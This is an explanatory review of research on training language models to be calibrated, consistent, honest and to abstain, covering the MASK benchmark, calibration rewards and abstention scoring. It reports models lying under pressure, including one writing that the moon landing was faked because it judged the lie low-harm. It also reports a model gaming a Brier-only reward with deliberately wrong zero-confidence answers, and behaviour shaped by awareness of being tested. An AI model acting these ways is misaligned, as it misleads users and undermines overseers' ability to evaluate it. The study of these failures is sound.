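# Can calibration, consistency, abstention and honesty be trained into language models as general dispositions?

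## What the four properties are, and how to tell a disposition from a learned behaviour

Large language models are programs that write text piece by piece, having learned from an enormous body of writing which piece tends to come next. Developers then train them further to work as assistants. Most of this later training concerns what a model answers, such as the right dose of a drug, code that runs, or a refusal to help build a weapon. Calibration, consistency, abstention and honesty are instead second-order properties, meaning that they describe how a model relates to its own answers, whatever those answers are about.

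A developer can train a model to say "I'm not sure" when someone asks about rare diseases, but it is harder to know what the model has learned. It may have acquired a disposition, a tendency that appears across many situations, including ones unlike those in training. Or it may have learned a behaviour tied to medical questions, and will still answer confidently without good grounds when the subject is tax law. The difference matters because nobody can list in advance every situation a widely used model will meet.

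### Four properties that come apart

Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often answers given with that confidence are correct. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Consistency means giving compatible answers to questions that are equivalent or logically linked. Someone who says that Ann is older than Ben should not later say that Ben was born first. Researchers often call the logical and probabilistic kind of consistency "coherence". Abstention is declining to answer when one does not know or when the question has no answer, as when a pharmacist says "I'd have to look that up". Honesty is saying what one believes to be true. A car seller who believes the brakes are worn and says so is honest even if the brakes turn out to be fine.

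A model can easily have one of these properties without another. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia however the question is phrased, and adds that the federal parliament sits there, is consistent but wrong. A model that accurately reports its confidence is honest, but it is miscalibrated if that confidence is far too high. A calibrated model can also be dishonest, for example if it assigns a 2% chance to a claim when asked neutrally, then asserts the claim in a press release it was instructed to write. A model that declines every question never states a falsehood, but it is useless.

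A highly capable model can still lack these properties. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic on an exercise in which expert teams worked through research scenarios with its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic rated the model highly capable at literature review but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", as it overestimated how new a minor variation on existing work was.

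### Putting a number on calibration

Suppose a model answers ten questions, reports 90% confidence in each answer, and gets six right. Its average confidence is 0.9 and its accuracy is 0.6, a gap of 0.3. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, since a model with a true success rate of 90% would get six or fewer right only about 1.3% of the time.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, extends this to a whole test. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

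ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a bin, N the number in the whole test, and the sum runs over the bins. If the same model gives ten more answers at 60% confidence and again gets six right, the gap in that bin is zero, and the ECE over all twenty answers is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0 = 0.15.

ECE can be zero even when a model's confidence carries no information about which answers to trust, and this limitation matters a good deal for questions of transfer. For example, a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero on a test where it gets 60% right. Other measures penalise this lack of information, including the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome.

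### Separating honesty from accuracy

Honesty is harder to measure because the evaluator needs to know the model's beliefs as well as its statements. In many tests, evaluators only count correct answers to factual questions and call the total truthfulness, so a model with more knowledge looks more honest.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's statements under pressure match its own beliefs. (MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge.) Each of its 1,500 examples centres on a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt, written by a person, puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some purpose, such as drafting a misleading press statement or standing by an earlier falsehood. Separate neutral prompts ask about the same proposition three times,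 and for yes-or-no propositions two further questions check that related answers are consistent. A second language model identifies the answer each reply commits to, and a program compares them. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief, and it is inaccurate if the belief contradicts the facts, so it can fail either test without failing the other.

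MASK defines a model's "belief" as a stable answer given without pressure, a definition that doesn't depend on whether models believe things as people do. Two checks support the measurement. Hand labelling of 150 examples agreed with the automatic verdict 86.4% of the time. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, after its pressured answers and outside the role it had been playing, whether it had told the truth, and its replies matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the clear cases. The benchmark is weaker on intent to deceive. The usual definition of a lie requires this intent, but MASK simply builds it into the scenarios, so some of what it counts as lying may be following an instruction or playing a part.

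In the 2025 results, lie rates for ten prominent models ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2, and none of the models shown was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

Scores have since risen considerably. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, they range from 42.4 to 96.28 out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scores 95.33. Scores still vary widely between developers. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives about 45% for the model it describes and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

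The claim that more capable models are less honest now looks doubtful as a general rule. *Smarter models lie less*, a reanalysis of the leaderboard, found that honesty scores rise with results on two capability benchmarks (correlations of 0.52 and 0.47), though on a third the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. The preview post *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports that most of seven newer models sit on or below the old trend of honesty falling as accuracy rises, but two sit far above it and are also near the top for accuracy. More reasoning does not reliably improve honesty scores either. On the leaderboard, extended reasoning raises Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 72.27 to 82.13, while o3-mini scores 49.73 at its lowest reasoning setting and 46.80 at its highest. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment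 in which models of similar size and accuracy differed widely in honesty between families. The most likely explanation is the one Ren and colleagues offered for their own high scorers, that the score reflects choices in design and fine-tuning. That is encouraging for training honesty, at least as MASK measures it.

However, the headline honesty score is one minus the rate of lying, so evasive answers count in the model's favour, as do cases where its neutral answers were too unstable to count as a belief. Scale Labs puts these at roughly 25–35% of responses. A model that lies in 30% of cases, tells the truth in 40% and evades in 30% scores 70, the same as one that lies in 30% and tells the truth in 70%. Training a model to abstain more, or making it less consistent, could therefore raise its honesty score without making it tell the truth more often.

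Results for a recent model also show that two tests of honesty can move in opposite directions. According to the third-party summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 95.4% on MASK in spring 2026. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported a lower honesty rate on MASK than for any Claude model released since Mythos Preview. When steered by a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives), the model would write that the moon landing was faked. Its reasoning text identified the claim as false but justified writing it because the request seemed "low-harm". Yet the company's broader automated audit found the same model somewhat more honest than its predecessors, with fewer false claims to have finished a task. A single honesty disposition would have moved both results the same way, so the lower MASK result looks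 more like a change in the model's judgement about when a falsehood matters.

### How the training works

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on chosen example texts. Each step adjusts the model's numerical weights to make the example a little more probable as its output. The model ends up imitating the examples, but it is always an open question which of their features it has learned.

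In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs, a scoring rule or a second model assigns each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Nobody has to write the ideal answer. But training reinforces any behaviour that scores well, so if a model can score well by hedging every answer, it will learn to do that.

Training text is on-policy if the model produced it and off-policy if people or other models supplied it. This distinction matters for second-order properties. Suppose someone who knows that a minor treaty dates from 1721 states the date without hedging in an off-policy example. If the model has not learned the date, training on the example teaches it the date but also teaches it to sound certain about things it has not learned. The model's own outputs avoid this mismatch because they start from what it can already produce.

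A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations, the numbers passing between its layers as it processes text. If a probe can use these numbers to classify statements as true or false, the activations contain information about truth. However, the model may not use this information when it generates text.

### How far facts and skills carry over

Facts learned in training can generalise poorly, which gives a low baseline for judging claims that calibration or honesty "generalises". In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Facts learned in ordinary training showed a similar asymmetry. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent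 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time.

Later work qualified this finding but did not overturn it. *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared giving models the same new information as fine-tuning data and as text in the prompt. Models drew several kinds of inference more flexibly from the prompt. Fine-tuned models made some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger structure of knowledge, and fine-tuning worked better when the training data also included inferences the model had drawn from the same facts in its prompt. The model could therefore already make these inferences, but fine-tuning on the facts alone did not lead it to make them.

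Skills generalise better, at least under some kinds of training. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained a model to navigate city streets using compass directions, then tested it with commands such as "left" and "right". RL raised its accuracy per step on the altered task from about 81% to 92%, while fine-tuning on worked examples reduced it to about 1%. A later paper, *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), attributes much of this kind of failure to training on one fixed wording of the instructions. Models fine-tuned on varied instructions also coped with new rules in a card game and a box-pushing puzzle.

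Even the success is modest, because compass directions and left-and-right are two versions of one task. Extending calibration from history questions to computer code, or honesty from trivia to a report on the model's own work, is a much bigger step.

### Why second-order properties might carry further, and why they might not

There is reason to expect calibration to generalise better than the knowledge tested in the reversal failure, which linked a particular name to a particular title and was stored in only one direction. The rule "state a confidence that matches your chance of being right" applies to any subject, from chemistry to football. If a model already has an internal signal of how likely it is to be right, and that signal works alike across subjects, then training need only connect the signal to what the model says, and a connection made in one subject would work in all of them.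 Narrow training does sometimes have broad effects, as in emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in many other ways.

People describe these properties without reference to a subject, but the training data always has one, and a model may fit the data with a rule that depends on it. Take a model that gets 60% of its training questions right while claiming 90% confidence. The developer wants it to learn to consult the internal signal, but it could also close the calibration gap by learning a much simpler rule, which is to always say "60%". On an easier subject, where the model gets 90% right, that rule would leave it underconfident by 30 percentage points. The other properties have shortcuts too. A model can learn to abstain whenever a question contains an unfamiliar name, or to be consistent by repeating its first answer, however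 bad it was. It may also learn to be honest where the training prompts made the stakes obvious and treat everything else as harmless, which is roughly how Mythos 5.1 behaved with the moon landing.

The internal signal of uncertainty may also differ between tasks. If the signal that a model is unsure of a date has little to do with the signal that a proof may be unsound, then training the model to express the first in words will not help it express the second.

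### What an experiment has to show

Results on the training distribution cannot show whether a model learned the intended disposition or a shortcut, because both look the same there. The first question about any experiment is therefore how far the test was from the training, and in what respect, such as a new subject, a new answer format or a new kind of situation. Gains usually shrink as that distance grows. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives an example from a related technique, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. Honesty directions built on the paper's own scenarios raised Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6% to as much as 81.2% on MASK. The gain was largest on known and supplied facts, and smaller on categories further from those scenarios, such as invented statistics.

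Behaviour under pressure is a separate matter from distance. A model may be honest on every subject until it has a reason to lie, and MASK is designed to give it one. Being watched is a subtler pressure, and a tendency that appears only during tests is unlikely to be a disposition. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaving the same whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

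Two further comparisons rule out other explanations. Any further training changes a model, so the trained model should be compared with a compute-matched baseline that received the same amount of training without the ingredient being tested. If both improve equally, the ingredient made no difference. A stricter control changes only the reward or the label. For example, an experimenter could keep the same questions and the same sentences ("I am 70% sure") but shuffle which confidence goes with which answer. If the model trained on shuffled labels does as well on new subjects, the original training only taught the model a way of talking about confidence.

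The last check is whether a model's gains in calibration or honesty came with more wrong answers or more refusals. Whether that trade is a good one depends on how the evaluator scores it. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in which models can't look things up, a correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and an abstention scores zero. With probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on this test and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was 0.57, slightly lower than Mythos 5's but within the margin of error. If each error lost three points, the threshold would rise to 75%, and Mythos 5.1's extra answers would look like a clear loss.

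## Calibration rewarded in one subject and tested in another

Developers train many reasoning models on mathematics and similar tasks with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. This encourages guessing, because a model with a 10% chance of solving a problem gets an average reward of 0.1 if it guesses and 0 if it answers "I don't know". If the model also states a confidence, that number doesn't affect the reward, so it has no incentive to express uncertainty rather than state 100% confidence in every guess.

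Researchers tried to train stated confidence before this style of RL existed. In 2022, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict its confidence in an answer, using measured accuracy as the target, as Damani, Puri and colleagues recount in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The same year, Kadavath and colleagues had models label answers "true" or "false" and took the probability of the label as the model's confidence. More recent work includes confidence in the reward.

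### A reward for stating the right confidence

Let y be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the confidence the model states, between 0 and 1. The Brier score for that single answer is (q − y)². The combined reward subtracts this from the usual reward for correctness:

R = y − (q − y)²

If the model's true chance of being right is p, it receives 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p and −q² with probability 1 − p. On average that is

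E[R] = p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward for any other q. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right, which earns p² on average. With p = 0.6, stating 90% confidence earns 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.27, while stating 60% earns 0.36.

Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Under a reward for calibration alone, a model can instead get the maximum score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, and it learned to do this, ending with a calibration error of zero and an accuracy of zero. Under the combined reward, such an answer earns 0, which is less than p² for any answer with a chance of being right.

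The logarithmic score also favours honest confidence, but its penalties have no upper limit, so it can still reward deliberately wrong answers. If it replaces the Brier score in the combined reward, an honest attempt scores below zero on average whenever the chance of success is below about 65%, and a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores higher. In a toy task, a model was given up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. The version trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. The version trained with the Brier score predicted 34.4% of draws correctly, with a calibration error of 0.02. On real questions, the logarithmic version did not resort to invalid answers and performed only slightly worse than the Brier version.

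The derivation shows the best behaviour on questions the model is rewarded for, but not which rule the model will learn or what behaviour that rule will produce on other questions.

### From one dataset to many

Damani and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They gave one copy of the model the combined reward and had it write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence. They rewarded another copy only for correctness.

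Both copies were then tested on six datasets outside the training data: TriviaQA (general trivia), SimpleQA (short questions about obscure facts), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), GPQA (graduate-level science), and two sets of mathematics problems. On HotpotQA, the combined reward gave an expected calibration error of 0.03, against 0.37 for the correctness reward, with nearly the same accuracy (62.1% and 63.0%). On the six new datasets, the error after training with the combined reward averaged 0.21, far higher than on HotpotQA but about half the original model's 0.40. Training on correctness alone raised the error to 0.46.

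For example, when asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, the model trained on correctness gave a wrong name with 100% confidence. The model trained with the combined reward also gave a wrong name, but it noted that this person was not a well-known oceanographer and stated 25% confidence.

Because calibration error can be low even when confidence is uninformative, the researchers also measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 if confidence is random or always the same, and 1 if it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. On the six new tests, AUROC was 0.54 for the original model, 0.50 after training on correctness and 0.68 after training with the combined reward, so some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones had carried over.

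However, a model could achieve most of the fall in calibration error, from 0.46 to 0.21, without this ability. At the trained model's accuracies, a model that always stated 50% confidence would have had an average calibration error of 0.23 on these six tests. The trained model's advantage is larger on the Brier score, where it scored 0.21 against 0.25 for a constant 50%. So it had learned something about its own answers, but less than the fall in calibration error suggests.

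The results look weaker when the training subject is mathematics. The same team trained the model on 15,000 problems with numerical answers and tested it on five datasets that included no mathematics training questions. Average calibration error was 0.25, compared with 0.49 after training on correctness alone and 0.45 before any training. AUROC rose only to 0.60. Stating 50% confidence in every answer would have beaten the trained model on both calibration error (about 0.20 against 0.25) and Brier score (0.25 against 0.28).

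The results behind these averages also varied widely between tests. On TriviaQA, training on mathematics cut calibration error from 0.37 to 0.10 and raised AUROC from 0.51 to 0.67, which is good evidence of transfer between very different subjects. On SimpleQA, the error fell from 0.81 to 0.54, but AUROC was 0.52, so the model's confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, the error rose from 0.00 to 0.34 because training made the model much too cautious on questions it answered correctly about 90% of the time.

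These figures limit the model's average confidence, because the gap between average confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the calibration error. Its average confidence was at most 66% on SimpleQA, where it got 12% right, and at least 56% on CommonsenseQA. If it was mostly overconfident on SimpleQA and mostly underconfident on CommonsenseQA, as seems likely, its averages were close to these limits, and it was more confident on the test where it got most questions wrong. A model that generally matched its confidence to its chance of success would not do that. The version trained on HotpotQA did better, with averages of about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA by the same reasoning, but its confidence still varied much less between the tests than its accuracy did.

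Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why calibration transferred as far as it did: the model reasons about its uncertainty in words, its confidence has to keep adapting during training as its accuracy improves, and the same network both answers and judges the answer. Their comparisons give some support to the first and third:

| Method, trained on HotpotQA | Calibration error on the six new tests | AUROC |
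|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, then a separate model trained to judge the answers | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness reward, then a calibration reward for the analysis and confidence only | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Combined reward | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The separate judge was almost as good as the combined reward on HotpotQA, with an AUROC of 0.66 against 0.69, but fell behind on new tests. A simple probe on the model's activations did even worse on those tests, with an error of 0.38. Telling the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error only from 0.46 to 0.39, and stopping the model trained with the combined reward from writing an analysis raised its error from 0.21 to 0.26. This suggests that most of the reduction in error came from the reward rather than the written analysis. None of these comparisons included a control with shuffled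 confidence labels.

The result held for both OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B. On new tests, the average error with OLMo-2-7B was 0.20 under the combined reward and 0.48 under the correctness reward. With Qwen3-8B it was 0.17 and 0.29. AUROC also improved for both models, and accuracy stayed within two percentage points.

One version of the mathematics training did lower accuracy on new subjects. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with written analyses of uncertainty, then applied the combined reward. This gave the best calibration on new subjects (0.18), but accuracy there fell from 47.8% in the original model to 43.8%. The researchers read the outputs and found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning, then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt warning against this raised accuracy to 49.8%. Mathematics training had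 taught the model to give numbers as answers, and this habit carried over to new subjects along with the better calibration.

### From mathematics to obscure facts

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim about transfer in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, concluding that calibration is a transferable "meta-skill" that a model can learn separately from factual knowledge. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on SimpleQA without further training.

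They derived the combined reward in a different way. Suppose that each user wants an answer only if its chance of being right meets some threshold, and that these thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The model states a confidence, and each user sees the answer only if that confidence meets their threshold. With suitable rewards for right answers, wrong answers and no answer, the average reward over all users is exactly y − (q − y)². The researchers had earlier tried the more direct approach of putting the threshold in the prompt and penalising wrong answers accordingly, but the model's refusals barely changed with the threshold. They also tried a reward that gives more weight to users with very low or very high thresholds, but their SimpleQA results do not include it.

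Another variant took the confidence from a second network instead of asking the model for it. PPO, the RL method the researchers used, trains this network, called the critic, alongside the model to predict the reward an output will receive. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the critic's prediction estimates the chance that the answer is correct. The researchers used the prediction at the end of each answer as the confidence.

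Both approaches worked well within mathematics. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems, calibration error was 0.632 for the original model, 0.560 after training on correctness alone, 0.177 for stated confidence trained with the combined reward, and 0.061 for the critic. AUROC rose from 0.715 for the original model to 0.902 for stated confidence and 0.881 for the critic. The combined reward did not reduce accuracy, which was 39.5%, compared with 36.1% for the correctness reward.

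The gains were smaller on SimpleQA. The table shows them alongside the results of the earlier study, which also trained on mathematics. The two studies calculate calibration error slightly differently, so comparisons within each study are more reliable than comparisons between them.

| Model and training, tested on SimpleQA | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B, original | 13.5% | 0.81 | 0.50 |
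| Correctness reward | 15.2% | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Combined reward | 12.0% | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Wu and colleagues: Qwen3-4B, original | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 |
| Combined reward | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 |
| Critic | 3.1% | 0.665 | 0.734 |

Wu and colleagues say their small model's calibration error is on a par with that of leading 2025 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The comparison is fair for Gemini, at 0.451, but Grok 4's error was clearly lower, at 0.307, and GPT-5's was much lower, at 0.098.

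An error of 0.459 is also poor calibration for a model that is right 5.8% of the time, and it suggests an average confidence of around 50%. A model that always said "50%" would have had an error of about 0.44 and a Brier score of 0.25, compared with the trained model's 0.341. The researchers also calculated that the model would act appropriately 54% of the time if it answered only when its confidence was at least 50%. Refusing every question would have scored 94%, because almost all its answers were wrong. So the model had not learned to recognise that it knew very little about the subject.

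The rise in AUROC from 0.561 to 0.704 is better evidence for the claim, because a model that gave every answer the same confidence could not produce it. After training on mathematics alone, the model was considerably better at ranking its factual answers by how likely they were to be right. Average accuracy does not by itself determine AUROC, as Wu and colleagues point out, but they also note that self-assessment can be easier for very weak models. A model that gets only the most famous facts right could score fairly well by being more confident about famous subjects.

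The SimpleQA results don't show how much of the improvement came from the calibration reward, because they include no model trained on mathematics with only the correctness reward and then asked for its confidence. On mathematics problems from the 2024 AIME, a school competition, that training alone improved ranking, raising AUROC from 0.787 to 0.877. Some of the gain on SimpleQA might therefore have appeared without any reward for calibration.

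The critic's results support the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues say the critic generalised less well than stated confidence, and its calibration error was higher. But it separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better (0.734 against 0.704), although it was trained using only the correctness reward. A network can therefore learn from mathematics how to rank factual answers, even when training doesn't reward a model for expressing doubt.

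The critic's behaviour within mathematics may help explain why its overall level was so far off. Its estimate fell when a solution ran into a contradiction, but not at the earlier step where the mistake occurred, and it rose when a check confirmed a result. Contradictions and confirming checks are common in long mathematical solutions but rare in a short answer about an obscure award.

The table also shows that ranking improved in only one of the two studies. Training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with the same kind of reward left its AUROC on SimpleQA at 0.52. The models differed in generation and earlier training, so the newer one may have started with better internal information about which answers it was likely to get right. So far, the "meta-skill" claim holds only for one model's ability to rank its answers, and not for its stated confidence levels, which are what calibration usually refers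 to.

### Training methods that lower confidence

Other methods change the probabilities a model gives to possible answers, rather than the confidence it states. Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the one people liked better, tends to make these probabilities too extreme. The methods mostly address this side effect.

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called CALM, which has two linked parts. The first trains the model to give the correct answers in its training data. The second adjusts how the first is scored, so that the model's probabilities on a separate set of questions are as spread out as possible while it still fits the training answers. The second part never uses the correct answers to those separate questions, and relies instead on the assumption that models trained on preferences are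 too confident, so spreading out their probabilities will move them in the right direction.

They trained four models on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and tested them on TriviaQA. To measure confidence, they sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share in each group. A model that gives the same answer in 18 of 20 samples counts as 90% confident. These are the average calibration errors:

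| Training on PopQA, tested on TriviaQA | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| CALM | 0.067 |
| No calibration training | 0.085 |
| Spreading out probabilities with a fixed weight | 0.102 |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning, best setting for each model | 0.111 |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning, standard setting | 0.133 |

Calibration-aware fine-tuning, an earlier method that adds a calibration term to ordinary fine-tuning, left every model except Vicuna-7B worse calibrated than its uncalibrated version, even though training and test both used short factual questions with the same answer format. Jin and colleagues tried a similar range of settings for this method and their own, so poor tuning is not an obvious explanation. CALM improved calibration on three of the four models and nearly matched the uncalibrated version on the fourth.

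CALM also reduced calibration error in all four models over a larger change, from general instructions to multiple-choice exams. Calibration error fell most in Mistral-7B, from 0.335 to 0.082, but that model's accuracy dropped from 59.8% to 51.6%. On a separate set of language tests, Llama-3.1 lost 5.8 percentage points. Jin and colleagues also found that results for these two models varied more across repeated training runs.

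The same experiment shows that good calibration in one setting may not carry over to another. Temperature scaling uses a single fitted number to flatten or sharpen all of a model's probabilities. When the researchers fitted that number on multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1 had a calibration error of 0.022 on similar questions. When they fitted it on general instructions, the error on the exams was 0.251, worse than the 0.178 without any correction.

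Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, add a calibration term to preference training. They trained Qwen3-4B on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and tested it on five other datasets. Their method had the lowest calibration error of all those compared on every dataset, between 1.46 and 10.44 percentage points lower than preference training alone. Calibration-aware fine-tuning, here in a regularised form, again did badly on one dataset. Its calibration error on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, was 30.6%, against 17.7% for preference training alone. It did slightly or moderately better than preference training on the other four.

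There are reasons to doubt that CATTO taught the model to judge its answers. After training on MMLU, the model's accuracy on the other datasets was only 17–40%, while models trained directly on those datasets reached 64–79%. On SNLI it got 38.7% right, compared with about 33% for random guessing among the three options. When a model is mostly guessing, almost anything that lowers its confidence will improve its calibration. Label smoothing, a simple technique that trains a model never to put all its probability on one answer, came within one percentage point of CATTO on four of the five datasets.

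CATTO's loss also has a weaker mathematical justification than the Brier score. It penalises the absolute gap between confidence and correctness, whereas the Brier score squares that gap. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected gap is 0.48 when the model's confidence is 60% and 0.40 when it is 100%, so the penalty favours overconfidence. In practice, Parikh and colleagues replace correctness with a softened estimate and also apply the loss to rejected answers, which may account for the improvement. But unlike the combined reward, the loss does not directly encourage accurate confidence.

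### How much a two-number correction can do

Lower calibration error on new datasets is weak evidence of a disposition if a correction that ignores the subject matter also achieves it. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful comparison because its method does not train the answering model. The method first estimates the confidence behind an answer, then corrects that estimate with a formula containing two fitted numbers. Another model then rewrites the answer with hedges such as "probably" or "I believe" to match the corrected estimate. A panel of three language models judges how confident the new wording sounds.

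The researchers fitted the formula on each of three datasets and tested it on all three: MMLU, SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Calibration error fell in every case. When the fitting and test datasets differed, the average reductions ranged from 12% to 62%, depending on the pair and how the method estimated confidence. The best confidence estimates came from checking how often repeated answers agreed in meaning.

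Sometimes the correction worked better when it was fitted on another dataset. With estimates based on repeated answers, fitting on MMLU reduced the error on MMLU by 50%, but fitting on TruthfulQA reduced it by 62%. Yeh and colleagues explain that this happens when a model errs in the same direction on both datasets but more strongly on the one used for fitting, which produces a stronger correction.

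A general drop in confidence probably explains much of the transfer in calibration error described above. Most of these models are overconfident on most tests, so lowering their confidence helps almost everywhere. It makes calibration worse where the model was already well calibrated or too cautious, as on CommonsenseQA after mathematics training. A general drop in confidence is much harder to credit for better ranking of right and wrong answers, so the AUROC results are stronger evidence.

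### Sampling from a requested distribution

Some researchers use "calibration" in a different sense, to mean producing outputs with requested probabilities. A model asked for a random number from 1 to 10 should give each number about a tenth of the time, but language models are usually poor at this. A model could simulate a fair die perfectly and still be badly overconfident about history, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. Still, training this ability is another case of training a general property of a model's outputs in a narrow setting.

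In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models with between 0.6 and 27 billion parameters. Each training prompt asked for one random number from a named probability distribution with given settings. One method taught the model the correct probability of every possible next token in the number, and the other trained it on many numbers drawn from the distribution. The second method needed about ten times as many training steps but gave similar results.

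The researchers trained the models on 24 families of distributions and kept another 12 for testing. Some test families, such as a bell curve cut off at both ends, closely resembled training families. Others were quite new, such as a distribution with four separate peaks, whereas no training family had more than one peak inside its range. The researchers scored the models by how far the sampled numbers would have to move to match the requested distribution. Training typically cut this distance by a factor of two to four, both on the new families and on new settings of the familiar ones. The improvement also held in a test with four rephrased prompts, where the fine-tuned models did better on their worst wording than the original model did on its best.

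The effect extended to requests in ordinary language. Baldelli and colleagues wrote 102 prompts asking for things like a random city, animal or food, and counted how many opening tokens (the short pieces of text a model produces) made up 90% of the model's probability. After training on numbers alone, that count grew by a factor of ten to a hundred. Most models also scored higher on NoveltyBench, which measures whether answers are good and different from one another. The models improved only partially when asked to write medical exam questions with the correct answers spread evenly over options A to D.

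A request for a random city has no single correct distribution, so a wider spread of answers does not show that the model chose the right probabilities. The tests on new mathematical distributions are stronger evidence of a general ability, because a model that merely spread its answers out would often score badly on them. The training also reduced some models' general ability, most of all in arithmetic reasoning, and the size of the loss varied between models. Their ability to predict ordinary text from a range of subjects was largely unchanged.

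## Training models to say they do not know

A model that states its confidence lets the reader decide whether to rely on its answer. Abstention takes that decision away from the reader, so someone has to choose how confident the model must be before it answers, and most tests and training rewards set that threshold poorly.

### When guessing pays

Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or no answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score. Much reasoning training scores answers the same way. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring is why models still state falsehoods confidently after developers have tried to stop them. They imagine two models with the same knowledge, one of which says "I don't know" when unsure while the other always guesses. The one that guesses scores higher, so a developer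 who chooses models by their scores will choose it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10, and the grader may still score an admission of ignorance below a reply with invented facts.

Their remedy is to penalise errors and to announce the penalty in the question. The examiner picks a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

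p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

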